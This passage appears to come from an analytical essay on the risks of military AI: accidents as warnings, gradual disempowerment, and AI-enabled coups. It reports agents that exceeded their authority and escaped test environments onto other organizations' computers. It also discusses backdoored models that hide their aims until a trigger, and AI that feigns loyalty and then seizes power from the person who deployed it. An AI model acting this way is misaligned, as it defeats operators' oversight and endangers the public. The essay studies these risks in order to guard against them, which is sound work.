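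With these invented numbers, if 40 per cent of takeover attempts come from weak systems, the regulation would have to prevent about 17 per cent of all attempts to cancel the extra risk from armed machines. If 90 per cent do, it would have to prevent about 63 per cent. These figures assume that the accident and the regulation are certain. If there were only an even chance of both happening, the first figure would double to about 35 per cent. In the 90 per cent case, even preventing every attempt would not be enough.

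Nuclear testing provides a precedent for an accident leading to limits on a military technology. In March 1954, the American nuclear test Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. The fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Public anger contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But the treaty took nine years and did not stop either superpower from building more weapons. Accidents with military automation have had even less effect. Armies kept using automated air defences after Patriot missile systems shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

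Military use of AI seems likely to cause more accidents. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect AI weapons to be unreliable in unfamiliar environments. Maas and colleagues note that conspicuous early failures can reduce a military's enthusiasm for a technology and slow its development. But armies can keep an accident secret, blame the enemy, or treat it as a fault to repair before the next battle. Laws on AI may not cover military systems. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military purposes.

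A terrorist group can kill thousands of people without having any chance of taking over a country. Similarly, there may well be a long period in which AI systems can do serious damage but can't take control. Damage in that period could serve as a warning, which weakens another objection, that no useful warning will come because an AI will be either too weak to frighten anyone or too strong to stop.

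### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators reported that agents had gone beyond what their operators had authorized. In some cases, agents meant to stay in a test environment reached other organizations' computers. The agents were generally pursuing their assigned tasks, or the scores attached to those tasks, by means nobody had permitted, and don't seem to have been seeking power for its own sake. The reports still make it more plausible that AI systems will act against their operators' wishes before they could succeed at a takeover.

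Part of this applies to military systems, because armed forces use general models from the same companies and want agents that finish long tasks with little help. A supply agent under pressure to deliver on time might take fuel from another brigade, much as an agent in a test gives itself access it wasn't granted. The airlift software that used up the evacuation fuel had a simpler version of the same fault.

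However, some of the agents were taking hacking tests. Breaking into a computer was close to what the evaluators had asked for, and the agents' mistake was to continue outside the permitted area. Developers also test models with some of the usual safeguards switched off. A model that leaves the permitted area in a hacking test may still behave well when it books cargo space. Armed forces keep many of their networks separate from the internet, which should help, although some of the agents got out of environments their operators believed were closed.

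Secrecy could make losing control of AI more likely in military use. A developer may be unable to see what its model does on a classified network, so the military command has to find problems itself. If an agent exceeded its authority in one task out of 1,000 and a command gave it 500 tasks a day, there would be an incident about every two days. Most would be trivial, such as reading a file that another office had restricted. The staff might get used to them and overlook a serious one, such as the agent sending vehicles somewhere without approval.

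Researchers could measure how far these findings apply to logistics by giving an agent authority over one brigade's fuel and a deadline that it can't meet with that fuel. The agent would be able to change another brigade's requests, but its instructions would forbid this. The researchers would count how often it did so anyway. They could then repeat the test with a parcel company's vans to see whether the military setting made any difference.

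### Dependence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI attempting to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen slowly as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, who can demand something in return. Britain gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1918, partly because so many of the soldiers who had fought in the First World War couldn't vote. If machines did the work and the fighting, governments would have less reason to listen to people. Each replacement could be sensible in itself, and a company or country that refused to make it would fall behind.

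Turchin and Denkenberger translate a passage from a 1959 novel by Stanisław Lem in which military planning leads to a loss of control over AI. Two superpowers automate their headquarters. The machine that sees further ahead wins, so each side keeps enlarging its own. The machine needs more and more information about the rest of society, and it begins to make decisions such as that the country should produce more of a certain kind of steel, for which it requests loans. If parliament debates the loans, the other side may gain the lead, so parliament loses its say. The elected government gives up control of a decision about supplies because it fears delay, although neither machine has rebelled.

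Dependence makes it harder to act on known faults. Suppose a command could switch off its planning software this year and lose 10 per cent of its deliveries while staff took over. In five years, when few of them remember how to plan by hand, it would lose 60 per cent. If a fault were sending 20 per cent of deliveries to the wrong place, the command would switch the software off this year, but in five years it would lose fewer deliveries by keeping it running, at least until engineers could repair it. A system whose aims differed from the commander's could then do a good deal of damage before the commander had a reason to switch it off.

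A planning system has much more influence over people's decisions than navigation satellites do. Armed forces already depend on those satellites, and nobody says that they have lost control to them. Satellites show drivers where their trucks are, but a planning system can affect where the trucks are sent and how much is spent on the system itself.

Civilian dependence makes up much of *R*₀ here. The United States has about 1.3 million active service members in a workforce of roughly 170 million, so replacing them would reduce people's bargaining power as workers far less than companies could by replacing everyone else. But if an army can no longer plan without faulty software, its country can't easily switch to another army in the middle of a war, whereas a shipping company with the same problem may lose its customers to a competitor. Soldiers also have a power that other workers lack, because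 nobody can seize or hold a state by force without some of them.

### A few people with obedient machines

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, discusses an earlier coup in Ghana in episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025). The new rulers needed other parts of society to cooperate for the country to function well. Davidson thinks very powerful AI might replace those people.

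Soldiers and logistics staff can make a coup fail by refusing to take part. In August 1991, members of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Suppose a plot needs 30 people, including drivers, fuel clerks and dispatchers, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it. If one refusal is enough to stop the plot, the chance that all 30 cooperate is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. If planning software and supply robots do the work of 25 of them, the chance that the other five cooperate is about 77 per cent.

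The software would have to refuse or expose the plot 72 per cent of the time to protect the state as well as the 25 people did. Real people don't decide independently, because they are more likely to refuse if someone else has and more likely to comply if they believe everyone else is complying. But the example shows why automated transport could matter to a plotter even if all the armed soldiers were still human.

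Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with AI-controlled forces. A head of state might persuade the army to buy machines that put his orders first. In one of its scenarios, officials deploy robots quickly because of tension with a rival. The developers have trained the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes obey an illegal order.

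The danger could also come from the developer that supplies the systems. Researchers have already trained models that hide their real aims until they receive a particular signal. A developer might secretly make military systems loyal to its chief executive. Forethought thinks this would be very difficult to do unnoticed today, but easier if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors. Emil Michael's fear that a developer might poison a model is a milder version of this concern. The army would test the systems, but the developer might be the only organization with enough expertise to find the hidden loyalty.

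A group with much better hacking tools than everyone else might instead break into the army's machines, particularly if many of them ran the same software. Or it might use advanced AI to build its own force quickly and in secret. Only this last route would work if the state's armed forces had no autonomous machines, so military adoption directly creates the other three. The gap between *R* and *R*₀ may therefore be wider for seizures of power than for an AI takeover.

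According to Forethought, a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so a plotter might need only a few thousand capable armed robots rather than a fully automated army. Ukraine has ordered far more ground robots than that, but most are remotely driven supply vehicles. Forethought is describing machines that can fully replace soldiers, which it says would require AI far beyond what existed when it published its report in April 2025.

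In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Shulman discusses how hard it would be to prevent coups once the army and the police both depend on AI. This dependence would remove an important safeguard, since police officers and soldiers can currently resist one another's illegal orders. The OpenAI employee who would rather have avoided military work regards harm to democracy as one of the most important risks of AI.

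A coup can also lead to a loss of control over AI. Forethought notes that a plotter might use AI that only appears loyal. After the coup succeeded, the AI would seize power from the plotter, who might by then have replaced the officers and officials who could have stopped it. Good alignment would prevent the AI's takeover but not the coup, and a plotter who could see that an AI was badly aligned would be less likely to use it.

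Protecting against both coups and loss of control is difficult. To prevent coups, Forethought wants autonomous military systems to judge whether some orders are legal and refuse illegal ones, even when a commander insists they are legal. But an army will be reluctant to trust a machine with such judgments in wartime, and a system that can overrule its commander may be harder to correct if its own aims are wrong. One compromise would be to let the system refuse an order and report it to several people, including some outside the chain of command, but take no other action. If a supply robot wrongly refused to carry ammunition to a battalion outside parliament, a person could check the order and deliver the ammunition instead.
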